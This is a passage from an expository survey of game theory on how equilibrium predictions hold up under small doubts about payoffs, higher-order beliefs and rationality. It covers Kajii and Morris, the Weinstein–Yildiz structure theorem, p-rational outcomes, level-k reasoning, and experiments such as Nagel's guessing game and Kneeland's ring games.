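Game theorists tested equilibria against small disturbances long before they studied higher-order beliefs. In Reinhard Selten's 1975 test, players occasionally *tremble* and choose an action by mistake. An equilibrium is *perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in games where every player must choose every action with some small probability. In state a of the e-mail game, (B, B) is not perfect, since any chance that the other player chooses A by mistake makes A strictly better. In state b, (B, B) is perfect, because a player who deviates alone loses 2, so B remains the better choice when trembles are small enough.

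An equilibrium passes Selten's test if just *some* pattern of trembles supports it. In 1988, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine replaced trembles with doubt about payoffs, but still required only that some sequence of nearby games justify the equilibrium. Kajii and Morris require the equilibrium to survive *all* nearby games. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) compares these tests in a single framework, in which each player either has the ordinary payoffs or is committed to one action. In the table, an *undominated* equilibrium never uses an action that is sometimes worse and never better than some alternative. A *strictly perfect* equilibrium survives every pattern of small trembles.

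| Elaborations allowed | Survives all of them | Justified by some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Any | a unique correlated equilibrium; a *p*-dominant equilibrium whose thresholds add up to at most 1; not every strict equilibrium | undominated correlated equilibria |
| Ordinary payoffs become common *p*-belief for every *p* below 1 | every strict equilibrium | undominated correlated equilibria |
| Types become independent in the limit | every strict equilibrium | undominated Nash equilibria |
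| Types are always independent | strictly perfect equilibria | perfect equilibria |

The right-hand column gives exact answers, for elaborations in which ordinary players never rule out any of the others' commitments. In the middle column only the last row is exact, and the other rows list conditions that are known to be enough. (The first row allows thresholds that add up to exactly 1 because the survey considers only sequences of elaborations whose probabilities settle down to a limit.)

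(B, B) passes every test in the table except the one in the first row of the middle column. Trembles can't remove (B, B) because the players' trembles are independent. When one player's type carries no information about the other's, an ordinary player always thinks her opponent is very likely ordinary too, and contagion requires a player who thinks otherwise.

Assuming that players tremble independently can hide problems even without contagion. In one of the survey's examples, player 1 has an action that gives her 1 if exactly one of two other players departs from the expected play, −1 if both do, and 0 if neither does. Her alternative always gives her 0. If the others tremble independently, one departure is far more likely than two, so she takes the action. If the only risk is that both are committed to departing, she chooses the alternative, however small that risk is.

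Strict equilibria also survive if the elaborations can have no more than a fixed number of states. Still, the failures don't necessarily require very rich information. For cyclic matching pennies, Kajii and Morris need only a little over 200 equally likely states when ε is 0.01. The number needed grows as ε shrinks, and they argue that an analyst who limits the number of states should count a doubt as small only in relation to that limit.

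The relevant row of the table depends on what the analyst is willing to assume about the players' information. Kajii and Morris remark that earlier work concentrated on independent elaborations "for no obvious reason", and argue that an analyst who doesn't want to assume even approximate common knowledge of payoffs has no grounds for restricting the elaborations at all. They don't offer robustness as a new way to choose between equilibria, because some games have no robust equilibrium. For those games, they recommend explicitly modelling the players' beliefs about one another's beliefs.

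Kajii and Morris also dispute Rubinstein's suggestion that people with limited powers of reasoning would behave as if the payoffs were common knowledge. Such people might not manage the long deduction that rules out Safe in cyclic matching pennies. But they would still try to outguess one another, and Kajii and Morris expect their guesses to depend heavily on what each happens to know.

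## Predictions when beliefs are known only to a finite order

Kajii and Morris measure doubt by the prior probability of unusual payoffs, meaning their probability before the players learn anything. In a card game or a laboratory experiment, that probability is a real feature of the situation. But for two firms about to compete for the first time, there may never have been a stage before they learned anything. They have opinions about each other's costs and about each other's opinions, and the analyst adds a prior to represent those opinions compactly.

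An analyst could try to measure beliefs directly by asking each player what the payoffs are, what the other player thinks they are, and what the other player believes about this player's beliefs. But she has to stop at some level, and can only guess at the beliefs above it. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that if she makes no assumptions about the levels she hasn't measured, she can predict only that players will choose rationalizable actions. In the A/B game every action is rationalizable, so this prediction rules out nothing.

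### When two players' beliefs are close

A player's *first-order belief* is a probability distribution over the possible payoffs. Her *second-order belief* is a joint distribution over the payoffs and the other player's first-order belief, and so on. The infinite list of these beliefs is her *belief hierarchy*.

Weinstein and Yildiz treat two belief hierarchies as close if they nearly agree on the first *k* orders for some large *k*, however much they differ at higher orders. In the e-mail game, a player who has seen many messages is therefore close to one for whom state b is common knowledge. The two are far apart when closeness is defined by common *p*-belief, but an analyst can check agreement on the first *k* orders, while no finite number of questions could establish common *p*-belief. The Weinstein and Yildiz definition also fits the usual idea of a small change, since beliefs at every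 order in a global game approach those of players who commonly know the payoffs as the noise vanishes.

### What a player with given beliefs might do

*Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) extends rationalizability to players who are unsure of the payoffs. Each type starts with all its actions, and actions are then eliminated in rounds. An action survives a round only if it is a best response, for that type, to some belief about the payoffs, the other players' types and their actions. That belief must match what the type already believes about payoffs and types, and assign positive probability only to actions that have survived so far for the other players' types. The actions that survive every round are called *interim correlated rationalizable*. They are exactly the actions that a type might choose when all players are rational and there is common belief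 in their rationality.

"Correlated" means that a player may expect the others' actions to vary with the true payoffs, even if nobody has information about those payoffs. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two players each decide whether to bet on one of two equally likely states. Betting costs 1, and if both bet, player 2 pays 3 to player 1 in the first state and player 1 pays 3 to player 2 in the second. If player 1 thinks that player 2 bets in the first state and not in the second, betting gives her 2 or −1, an average of 1/2, so betting is rationalizable. If she had to treat his choice as independent of the state, betting would give her −1 on average, however likely he was to bet.

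Such beliefs can look odd, but without them the answer would depend on more than belief hierarchies. Dekel and colleagues give two models in which the players have identical hierarchies, yet one action is rationalizable in only one of the models if beliefs must satisfy independence. When correlation is allowed, the hierarchy settles which actions are rationalizable, and its first *k* orders settle which actions survive *k* rounds. The first round uses only beliefs about payoffs. The second also uses beliefs about which actions the others have left, and those depend on the others' first-order beliefs. (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, extend the concept to populations in which no individual affects the aggregate.)

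### The same twenty answers with opposite results

Suppose the analyst has measured 20 orders of belief, and every answer fits common knowledge of the A/B payoffs. The following types would give those answers:

- Type 0 is certain that B is dominant.
- Type 1 is certain that the payoffs are the usual ones and that the other player is type 0.
- Type 2 is certain that the payoffs are the usual ones and that the other player is type 1, and so on.

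Type 0 can only choose B. Type 1 is therefore certain that the other player will choose B, so she chooses it too, and the same reasoning applies to each type up to type 20. Type 20's beliefs differ from common knowledge of the payoffs only at the 21st order and above. If type 0 is instead certain that A is dominant, then A is the only rationalizable action for every type up to type 20, although the analyst's 20 measurements are the same in both cases.

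The players in these chains have no common prior. If two players are both type 20, each wrongly believes the other is type 19. Weinstein and Yildiz get the same result with a common prior, using an e-mail game whose ordinary payoffs are those of the A/B game divided by five. Unusual payoffs have probability 1/2, and each message has a 1/2 chance of being lost. A player waiting for a message then assigns probability 2/3 to the exchange having stopped at the earlier of the two possible points.

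If A is dominant under the unusual payoffs, then at each later step B is worth at most 2(1/3) − 3(2/3) = −4/3, in the units of the A/B game, and every type chooses A. If B is dominant under the unusual payoffs, then B is worth at least 2(2/3) − 3(1/3) = 1/3 at each later step, and every type chooses B. The second result requires unreliable computers, because the earlier breakdown must be more than 3/5 likely, which happens only if over a third of messages go missing.

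This doesn't contradict the finding that (A, A) survives every small doubt about payoffs under a common prior. The usual payoffs have a prior probability of only 1/2 in both versions, so neither is a nearby game in Kajii and Morris's sense. The probability that player 2 sends and receives exactly 20 messages in total is less than one in a million. Kajii and Morris allow only small changes to the prior but any change to the beliefs of an unlikely type, while Weinstein and Yildiz allow any change to the prior but only small changes to a type's beliefs.

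### The structure theorem

The general result needs a *richness condition*, which requires that every action of every player be strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. Suppose an action is rationalizable for a type from a model with finitely many types and possible payoffs. By the *structure theorem*, there are types arbitrarily close to the original for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It is also the only rationalizable action for every type close enough to those new types. The theorem still holds if the analyst considers only finite models with a common prior.

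The action need not belong to any equilibrium. If it survives *k* rounds of deletion, it is a best response to some belief about actions that survived *k* − 1 rounds. The proof replaces each of those actions with a type that can choose only that action and whose beliefs are unchanged up to order *k* − 1. The argument fails if there are ties, so an earlier step breaks them by giving slightly more probability to payoffs that make the desired action dominant.

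In matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match, the construction can make Heads her only rationalizable action. She is certain that player 2 will show Heads, because she thinks he is certain that she will show Tails. She thinks he expects Tails because he believes she is certain that he will show Tails, as he would if he were certain that she would show Heads. These four steps can repeat until the chain reaches someone with a dominant action, at an order the analyst hasn't measured.

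A type with several rationalizable actions is therefore on a boundary, since each of those actions is the only rationalizable one for some type arbitrarily close to it. Types with a single rationalizable action are *generic* in the topological sense, which means that there is one arbitrarily close to every type and that small enough changes in its beliefs leave its action the same. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this does not mean few players have several rationalizable actions, because "generic" in this sense does not describe how often a type occurs.

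### Why refining the prediction doesn't help

Game theorists often deal with multiple outcomes by adding a *refinement*, a rule that discards some equilibria. Suppose an analyst predicts B in the A/B game because both players prefer (B, B). She can't rule out that her subject is type 20 in the chain that leads to A. If he is, A is his only rationalizable action, so her refinement must select it. An analyst who predicts A because it is risk dominant has the same problem with the chain that leads to B. Weinstein and Yildiz prove more generally that a refinement's prediction is robust to errors about higher-order beliefs if and only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the analyst could have made it without the refinement.

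This undercuts the case for selecting an equilibrium by adding one particular kind of doubt and letting it shrink. Global games select the risk-dominant equilibrium when private noise shrinks and the players' other information stays fixed. Weinstein and Yildiz use an example from Morris and Shin in which the public information improves too. In the global game with a public report *y*, let the variance of the report always be 5σ/√(2π), or about twice the standard deviation σ of the private signals. As σ shrinks, the private signals become far more accurate than the report, and beliefs at every order approach common knowledge of *t*. The equilibrium stays unique, but in the limit its cutoff *c* solves

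$$c = 5\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\,(c-y)}{5}\right).$$

Players whose signals are near 2 choose A if the report is 2, which puts the cutoff at about 3.5, but choose B if the report is 3, which puts it at about 1.5. A report of 3 when *t* is near 2 becomes extremely unlikely as the noise shrinks, but that depends on the prior, which this analyst doesn't know. To defend risk dominance with a global game, she would need evidence that the players' doubts come from private errors of the right kind.

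Rationalizability itself, however, gives predictions that survive such errors. If an action isn't rationalizable for a type, deletion removes it after finitely many rounds, which use only finitely many orders of belief. In the game between Ann and Bob from the first section, an analyst who has measured two orders of belief accurately enough can exclude r and z, whatever the players believe at higher orders. When repeated deletion leaves a single outcome, as it does in many games, the analyst can predict it without knowing the whole hierarchy.

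### The unrefinable folk theorem

Repeated games have so many equilibria that economists rarely work without refinements. By the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can get almost any feasible combination of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets more than the others could hold her to. Applied work often concentrates on the efficient equilibria. The *unrefinable folk theorem* in Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (2012) shows that this choice isn't robust either. For each such combination of payoffs not on the edge of the set, there are types arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the game who have only one rationalizable plan and expect approximately those payoffs.

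The proof uses chains like those in the A/B game, except that each type also gives a small probability λ to the beliefs of a type that can only follow the equilibrium plan. With the remaining probability, the payoffs are the usual ones and the other players are one step lower in the chain. The equilibrium plan is the only best response in the first case and a best response in the second, so it is the only rationalizable plan.

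The paper proves a second version to address the possible objection that a type with a dominant plan for an entire repeated game is far-fetched. In this version, it is common knowledge that the players are repeating the same game with a known discount factor, and they are unsure only about that game's payoffs. The conclusion still holds up to any date the analyst chooses.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate the method with a prisoner's dilemma played twice. Suppose that in each round both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. *Tit-for-tat* means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's first move. The construction has three steps:

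1. One type is nearly certain that these are the payoffs, expects no reaction to what she does, and always defects.
2. A second type thinks she is almost certainly facing the first. She gives a tiny probability to cooperation being dominant and her opponent always cooperating. She defects at first, but if she sees cooperation she concludes that the unlikely case is true and cooperates in the second round.
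3. A third type thinks she is almost certainly facing the second, and gives the same tiny probability to the unlikely case. Cooperating first will cost her 1 now but let her exploit him next round, for a total of 3 instead of 2. She therefore cooperates at first, and then copies what she has seen for the same reason as the second type. Her only rationalizable plan is tit-for-tat.

When two players of the third type meet, they cooperate in both rounds, though each was almost certain that the other would defect in the first round and that she herself would defect in the second. The structure theorem guarantees only that a type will follow the plan, so it can't support claims about players' expected payoffs. To support such claims, the 2012 paper requires the plan to be part of a Nash equilibrium, and it proves that this condition is necessary.

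### Keeping some facts common knowledge

The richness condition drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs. In an auction, for example, it requires even an absurdly high bid to be dominant under some possible payoffs, so it cannot be common knowledge that bidders are rational, understand the rules and prefer to pay less. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, calls this test unnecessarily demanding in many settings and studies what happens when the analyst keeps some of these assumptions.

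One procedure starts by listing the actions that are dominant under some payoffs the players consider possible. It then adds any action that is the only best response to some belief about the payoffs and the actions already listed, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. A small change in beliefs can make a rationalizable action on the final list uniquely rationalizable, provided that other listed actions justify it. A later *Erratum* also requires those other actions to have a justification of the same kind.

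In the A/B game, suppose it is common knowledge that the payoffs are either the usual ones or ones that make A dominant. The list then contains only A, because B is never a best response to A. Nearby types may have A as their only rationalizable action, but no type has only B. Every type choosing A is always an equilibrium, so a rule that selects this equilibrium makes a robust prediction, while a rule that selects (B, B) does not. If only B can be dominant, the opposite holds. The robust choice between the two equilibria therefore depends on which action the analyst thinks the players could imagine being dominant.

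In other games, keeping such assumptions does not help. In one of Penta's examples, two people each propose 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 as the amount of a public good, and the average of their proposals takes effect. Both want the average to be as close as possible to an ideal amount θ, which is one of the same five numbers. Only 0 and 1 are ever dominant. But someone who expects the other to propose 0, and thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1/4, should propose exactly 1/4. Similar beliefs justify 1/2 and 3/4, so the list contains every proposal. If the players know that θ is 1/2, all five proposals are rationalizable, and small changes in higher-order beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable proposal, without adding any payoffs to the original model.

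### Which differences in beliefs affect play

In the A/B game where only A can be dominant, a player's infinite hierarchy affects which actions she has left only through the round in which deletion removes B, if it ever does. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) shows that a similar simplification works for every finite game. A record of which actions a type has left after each round is enough to determine its rationalizable actions. A finite *automaton*, a diagram with finitely many nodes joined by arrows, generates all the possible records. In the A/B game, its two nodes are {A, B} and {A}. A type at {A, B} either stays there or moves to {A} in the next round, and a type at {A} stays there permanently.

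Different payoffs give different automata. In one of their coordination games, the unusual payoffs make action b dominant for player 1 and action a dominant for player 2. Player 1 can then have only b left after an odd-numbered round and only a left after an even-numbered round.

An analyst who cares about one game can therefore measure much less than full distributions over other people's distributions. But she still faces the original difficulty, because an automaton can stay at {A, B} for any number of rounds before it moves. Observing 20 rounds without a deletion doesn't rule out a deletion in the 21st.

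### How much weight the nearby types deserve

The structure theorem shows that an analyst can't exclude certain types by measuring finitely many orders of belief, but not that anyone has such beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012) consider it an important drawback of structure theorems that the argument may rely on types far from the payoffs and information in the original model. This drawback is partly reduced in the repeated games where only the single-round payoffs are in doubt and in Penta's public-good example, because the types they use are less exotic. Those types still need a long and precisely arranged chain of beliefs.

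An analyst who has a prior over the possible models can say more. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the A/B payoffs are common knowledge, that the players are in the e-mail game that leads to A, and that they are in the one that leads to B. She finds that player 2's beliefs fit common knowledge up to the 20th order. Either e-mail game would produce that finding only about once in a million times, so she should be almost certain that the payoffs are common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz give this kind of example in the 2007 paper and accept that such an analyst can use a stronger solution concept than rationalizability. This doesn't help an analyst who has no grounds for giving common knowledge a substantial prior probability.

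Others redefine closeness so that nearby types must behave similarly. This removes the sensitivity by definition, but the analyst must still work out how precisely she would need to measure beliefs. The structure theorem also assumes that players are certain of one another's rationality at every level. If that certainty weakens at higher levels, predictions are no longer sensitive to very high-order beliefs.

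## Doubt about the other player's rationality and limited depth of reasoning

Suppose now that the players know the payoffs but have some doubt about one another's rationality.

Predictions that come from deleting strictly dominated actions can hold despite a fair amount of doubt about the other player's rationality. In the game between Ann and Bob from the first section, Ann avoids z as long as she assigns probability above 7/11 to Bob being rational and therefore avoiding r. Every strict deletion in a finite game has a similar margin for doubt. Dekel and Gul therefore find that players still choose only actions that survive repeated strict deletion if the payoffs and everyone's rationality are common *p*-belief, with *p* close enough to 1.

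### When everyone is probably rational

Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2015), in *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria*, study correlated equilibrium when players may doubt each other's rationality. They assume a common prior, and that in every state each player believes with probability at least *p* that all the others are rational. An irrational player may do anything. A *p-rational outcome* is any distribution over combinations of actions that can arise under these conditions.

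Requiring common *p*-belief in rationality in every state would make every player rational in every state, which brings back the original assumption. This is because a player knows whether her own action is a best response to her beliefs, so she can give her own rationality a positive probability only if she is rational. Germano and Zuazo-Garin's condition allows for irrational players but limits how common they are. Each player is rational with probability at least *p*, and when she is, she thinks the others are rational with probability at least *p*, so everyone is rational with probability at least *p*².

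One can compute the *p*-rational outcomes by giving each player two copies of every action, one for when she is rational and one for when she isn't. The obedience conditions of correlated equilibrium apply only to the rational copies. Whichever copy a player uses, she must assign probability at least *p* to the others using rational copies. All these conditions are linear inequalities, which a computer can solve easily.

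In one of their two-by-two examples, T and L are strictly dominant:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Only an irrational player chooses B or R. Write π with two subscripts for the probability of each pair of actions. The row player must give L a probability of at least *p* whether she has chosen T or B, and the column player must do the same for T, so

$$\pi_{TL}\ge p(\pi_{TL}+\pi_{TR}),\quad \pi_{BL}\ge p(\pi_{BL}+\pi_{BR}),$$
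$$\pi_{TL}\ge p(\pi_{TL}+\pi_{BL}),\quad \pi_{TR}\ge p(\pi_{TR}+\pi_{BR}).$$

Let *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. The inequalities imply that (T, R) and (B, L) each have probability at most *r*π_TL, and that (B, R) has probability at most *r*²π_TL. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, π_TL is at least 1/(1 + *r*)², which equals *p*². With *p* = 0.99, the players choose (T, L) at least 98.01 per cent of the time. With *p* = 0.8, this lower bound falls to 64 per cent.

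More generally, when *p* is close enough to 1, each player chooses an action that repeated strict deletion would remove with probability at most 1 − *p*. (Germano and Zuazo-Garin state this as a bound on the chance that *anyone* does so, which is slightly too strong. Two players who err independently 1 per cent of the time satisfy all four inequalities for *p* = 0.99, and at least one of them errs 1.99 per cent of the time.)

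The set of *p*-rational outcomes changes continuously with *p*. At *p* = 0 it contains every distribution, and as *p* approaches 1 it shrinks to the set of correlated equilibria, for much the same reason as with small doubts about payoffs. Dekel and Gul show that a weaker condition is enough for this convergence when players share a common prior. It requires only a high overall probability that the payoffs are as specified and everyone is rational, even if some types have serious doubts.

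The stronger condition, however, helps strict equilibria survive. Suppose that in the A/B game everyone always believes the other player is rational with probability at least 3/5. If all rational players choose B, B is a best response for each of them, whatever the irrational players do. Contagion can't begin, because the condition excludes any type who thinks she is probably facing someone committed to A. The row player who hears the alarm in the first section's variant violates this condition for any *p* above one half.

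The common prior matters here too. The published version of *Bounded rationality and correlated equilibria* points out that without it, any combination of actions is possible even when *p* is 1. Every player may be irrational while the others are wrongly certain that she is rational.

Germano and Zuazo-Garin allow mistakes of any size but make them rare. *Common belief in approximate rationality* (2018) instead considers players who may settle for somewhat less than their best payoff and who hold beliefs about how much the others are willing to give up. In the game between Ann and Bob, Bob's payoffs from l and c always add up to 4, so the better of the two gives him at least 2 on average, while r gives him 0. Ann can therefore exclude r even if she thinks Bob is careless, as long as she is sure he wouldn't give up as much as 2.

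### Estimating *p* from what people do

Germano and Zuazo-Garin also work backwards from observed behaviour to find the largest *p* for which it is a *p*-rational outcome. For penalty kicks in professional European football between 1995 and 2000, this *p* is about 0.96. Goalkeepers jumped to the right a little too often, but players otherwise came close to optimal play.

Laboratory subjects also scored about 0.96 in a symmetric game of matching pennies. When the experimenters raised one of the row player's payoffs from 80 to 320, the score fell to about 0.80. In equilibrium, the row player should still choose each row half the time, because the column player's payoffs haven't changed, but row players chose the row with the raised payoff 96 per cent of the time. In a game that can be solved by two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies, the score was about 0.86.

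These numbers are lower bounds on how often players chose rationally, because the calculation assumes a common prior. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places, and each goes to the place the other prefers. If this always happens, the calculation gives *p* = 0, although each may have made the best choice given a mistaken belief about where the other would go. A low figure can therefore reflect irrational choices or mutually inconsistent beliefs, and the frequencies alone don't distinguish the two.

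### Why repeated weak deletion fails

An action is *weakly dominated* if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Many game theorists have deleted such actions repeatedly, as they do strictly dominated ones, and defended this by assuming that players are rational and *cautious*, meaning that they give every action of the other players a positive probability. Such a player never chooses a weakly dominated action, because she thinks the case in which it does worse could happen.

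But caution conflicts with certainty about rationality. If Ann is certain that Bob will avoid an action, she gives it probability zero, which isn't cautious. So when some action is irrational, caution and rationality can't both be common knowledge, though they can be nearly so. Tilman Börgers worked out the implications of this weaker assumption in 1994. Dekel and Gul give the argument that common *p*-belief in the payoffs, rationality and caution, with *p* close to 1, supports one round of weak deletion followed by repeated *strict* deletion.

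The two procedures give different answers in this game:

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

For the column player, l weakly dominates r, so both procedures delete r. U then does at least as well as D against l and better against c, so repeated weak deletion removes D next. The column player then prefers c to l, which leaves only (U, c). The procedure that near-common belief supports stops after deleting r, because no remaining action is strictly dominated, and so allows all four combinations of U and D with l and c.

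To see how (D, l) can happen, suppose the row player gives l a probability of 0.98, r 0.015 and c 0.005. She is cautious and almost certain that the column player will choose l, which is rational for someone who expects D. D is then worth 0.995 to her and U only 0.985, so she chooses D. A column player who gives D a probability of 0.99 expects 1.99 from l, 1.98 from r and 0.02 from c, so she chooses l.

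U and D give the row player the same payoff against l, so her choice depends on how she divides her remaining 2 per cent of doubt between r and c, which the assumption doesn't restrict. If one of her actions were strictly dominated, the alternative would give a higher payoff by a fixed margin against every opposing action she takes seriously, and a small enough doubt couldn't change her choice.

Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had reached the same procedure in 1990, starting from doubt about payoffs. They applied repeated weak deletion to every game in which the original payoffs are very likely to be almost common knowledge. Together, the surviving combinations from these games were the ones that survive one round of weak deletion followed by repeated strict deletion. In the example, D would survive if there were a slight chance that the column player's payoffs make r dominant.

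### Equilibrium without beliefs about rationality

One can also try to justify equilibrium without assuming anything about what players believe about one another's rationality. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, consider rules that pick out a set of *plausible* actions for each player, both in a game and in all its subgames. A subgame here is what remains after removing some of either player's actions. They impose two conditions:

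- *Rationality*: a single belief about the opponent makes all of a player's plausible actions best responses.
- *Inheritance*: plausible actions stay plausible when we remove implausible ones.

In matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match, suppose that only Heads is plausible for player 1 and only Tails for player 2. If we remove player 2's Heads, inheritance requires player 1's Heads to remain plausible. But her best response to Tails is Tails, so rationality fails. Similar checks rule out every answer except the one in which both faces are plausible for both players, as in the Nash equilibrium.

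When every subgame of a two-player game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the plausible actions must be those the players choose with positive probability in equilibrium. This covers almost all zero-sum games and any game where repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions solves every subgame, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A separate theorem covers symmetric two-player games that have exactly one equilibrium whenever both players have the same available actions. For these games, the conditions need to hold only in subgames that preserve the symmetry.

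Neither theorem covers the A/B game, where the two conditions allow A alone, B alone or both actions. These possibilities match the game's three equilibria, and the conditions don't select among them. In some other games, no rule can satisfy both conditions. Brandl and Brandt give an example of a four-by-three game that has a single Nash equilibrium but whose subgames place incompatible requirements on which actions are plausible. The argument also doesn't extend to three or more players, who may disagree about what a third player will do or believe that two opponents' actions are correlated. Even where the result applies, it identifies which actions players use but not how often they use them.

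It is debatable how much weaker these assumptions are than the usual ones. Brandl and Brandt show that inheritance can replace common knowledge of rationality. If we relax the rationality condition so that a different belief may justify each action, rationalizability is the largest rule that satisfies both that condition and inheritance. Players no longer need to know that their opponents are rational, but they must share an understanding of how judgements about a game carry over to smaller games that they aren't playing. The theorems require both conditions to hold exactly, so they don't cover cases where that understanding is slightly imperfect.

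### Confidence that fades at higher orders

People may be fairly sure that others are rational, less sure that others think the same of them, and quite unsure about beliefs several levels up. Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, let confidence in rationality vary in this way across orders of belief. They find that the sensitivity in the structure theorem persists if confidence stays above a threshold at every order, and disappears if confidence approaches zero at higher orders.

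The chains of types in the A/B game illustrate both cases. Take the chain that starts with a type 0 who is certain that B is dominant, and suppose that confidence in rationality is 0.9 at every order. Type 1 expects B with probability at least 0.9, above the 3/5 she needs, so she must choose B if she is rational. Type 2 can reason the same way about type 1. The doubt doesn't build up along the chain, because 0.9 is enough at each step to determine what a rational type will do. Type 20 must still choose B, or A in the chain that starts with A.

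Now suppose that confidence falls below 2/5 from the tenth order on. Type 20 reasons about type 1 through 19 layers of beliefs about beliefs, and at that distance type 1 has little confidence that type 0 is rational. Type 1 might expect type 0 to choose either action, so A and B are both possible for type 1. Both are then possible for type 2, and so on up to type 20, whichever action is dominant for type 0. The 21st order of belief then no longer matters to an analyst who has measured the first 20, but she still can't predict which action type 20 will choose.

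### Players who stop reasoning

Limited reasoning can end the chain of beliefs more abruptly. Strzalecki, in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, showed that when players take only finitely many steps of "they think that I think", predictions don't depend on beliefs at very high orders. A player who takes five steps behaves the same way under two chains of beliefs that first differ at the 21st order.

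Her choice then depends on what she assumes at the point where her reasoning stops. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players in the A/B game choose at random, B has an expected payoff of −0.5 for a level-1 player, so she and all higher-level players choose A. If level-0 players are drawn to the payoff of 2 and choose B more than 60 per cent of the time, all higher-level players choose B. The analyst can therefore ignore beliefs beyond the depth at which players stop reasoning, but must know how level-0 players behave, or at least how other players think they behave.

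Limits on attention can have a similar effect. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, showed that players can again coordinate in Rubinstein's game if they don't carry out every step of the induction, for instance because a player can't tell large message counts apart.

The players' own depth of reasoning does not have to be limited. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) let players have infinite depth but suspect that others may not, or suspect that others suspect it. For a class of models, they found that every strict equilibrium is then robust to the changes in beliefs that the structure theorem uses. In an earlier version, Heifetz and Kets (2014) stress that this "grain of naiveté" can be arbitrarily small, and that the result holds even with almost common belief that everyone's depth is infinite. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing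 naiveté* extends the result for global games to cases in which finite depth is only an "extremely remote rumor".

The kind of doubt therefore matters a great deal. A constant 10 per cent doubt about rationality at every order does not remove the structure theorem's sensitivity in the A/B chains, whereas a far smaller suspicion about depth of reasoning does remove it in Heifetz and Kets's models. An analyst who wants to use their result to defend (B, B) has to argue that players have this suspicion. That seems plausible for real people, since they have met others who stop reasoning after a step or two.

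### The guessing game

Much of the early evidence on how many steps of reasoning people take comes from a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so there is no reason to guess above 66.7. If nobody does, there is no reason to guess above 44.4. Repeating the argument leads to 0, the only equilibrium.

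Rosemarie Nagel reported the best-known experiment on this game in 1995. Groups of 15 to 18 students in Bonn played four rounds, with a prize of 20 marks a round. In the first round the average guess was about 37 and nobody chose 0. Many guesses were near 33 and 22, which are the level-1 and level-2 answers if level-0 players choose at random and so average 50. In sessions where the target was half the average instead of two-thirds, the first-round average was about 27. Guesses fell towards 0 in later rounds. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game with 19,196 participants and a prize of 5,000 kroner, the average was about 33.

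We can use the same game to ask how much naivety these results imply. Suppose that in a large group a share *s* guesses 50 on average, while everyone else is fully rational and knows *s*. The rational players' guess *x* then solves

$$x=\tfrac{2}{3}\big[(1-s)x+50s\big].$$

With *s* = 0.05, *x* is about 4.5, and with *s* = 0.1 it is about 8.3, so the prediction changes smoothly as doubt grows. An average of 37 would require nearly half the group to be naive, with the rational players guessing about 24.5. Nagel's results therefore don't show that slight doubts about rationality make the prediction collapse. If this model is roughly right, first-time players are far from the ideal case of common knowledge of rationality.

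In *cognitive hierarchy* models, players know that the people below them differ in level. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong, who developed the approach, found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted data from many games. A level-2 player who assumes this average thinks 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. She therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses about 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model.

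A single guess is ambiguous in both models. Someone who guesses 33 may be unable to reason further, or may be able to reason all the way to 0 but expect the others not to. The estimated depth of reasoning also depends on what the analyst assumes about level 0.

### Ring games

Terri Kneeland designed an experiment, published in 2015, that separates the orders of belief without specifying level-0 behaviour. Four players sit in a ring. The payoff of each of the first three players depends on that player's own action and the next player's. Player 4 has a strictly dominant action. Subjects play two versions of the game in each of the four positions. The versions differ only in player 4's payoffs, which make a different action dominant in each.

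A rational subject in position 4 changes her action between the two versions. In position 3, her own payoffs don't change, so she has a reason to change her action only if she believes that player 4 is rational. In position 2, she must also believe that player 3 believes this, and position 1 requires one more level of belief. Kneeland assumes that subjects who don't reason as far as player 4's payoffs ignore the change and so choose the same action in both versions.

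| What the subject's choices reveal | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| She is rational | 93% |
| She also believes that others are rational | 71% |
| She also believes that others believe this | 44% |
| She also holds beliefs of this kind one level higher | 22% |

Rationality was therefore more common than belief in it. Most subjects who failed to respond in position 3 were rational in position 4. A subject who knew that 93 per cent of the others were rational would have had ample reason to rely on them in any game with a margin like Ann's. Yet 22 per cent of subjects were rational but didn't act as if others were. Germano and Zuazo-Garin cite Kneeland's estimates as evidence that departures from equilibrium come largely from inconsistent beliefs.

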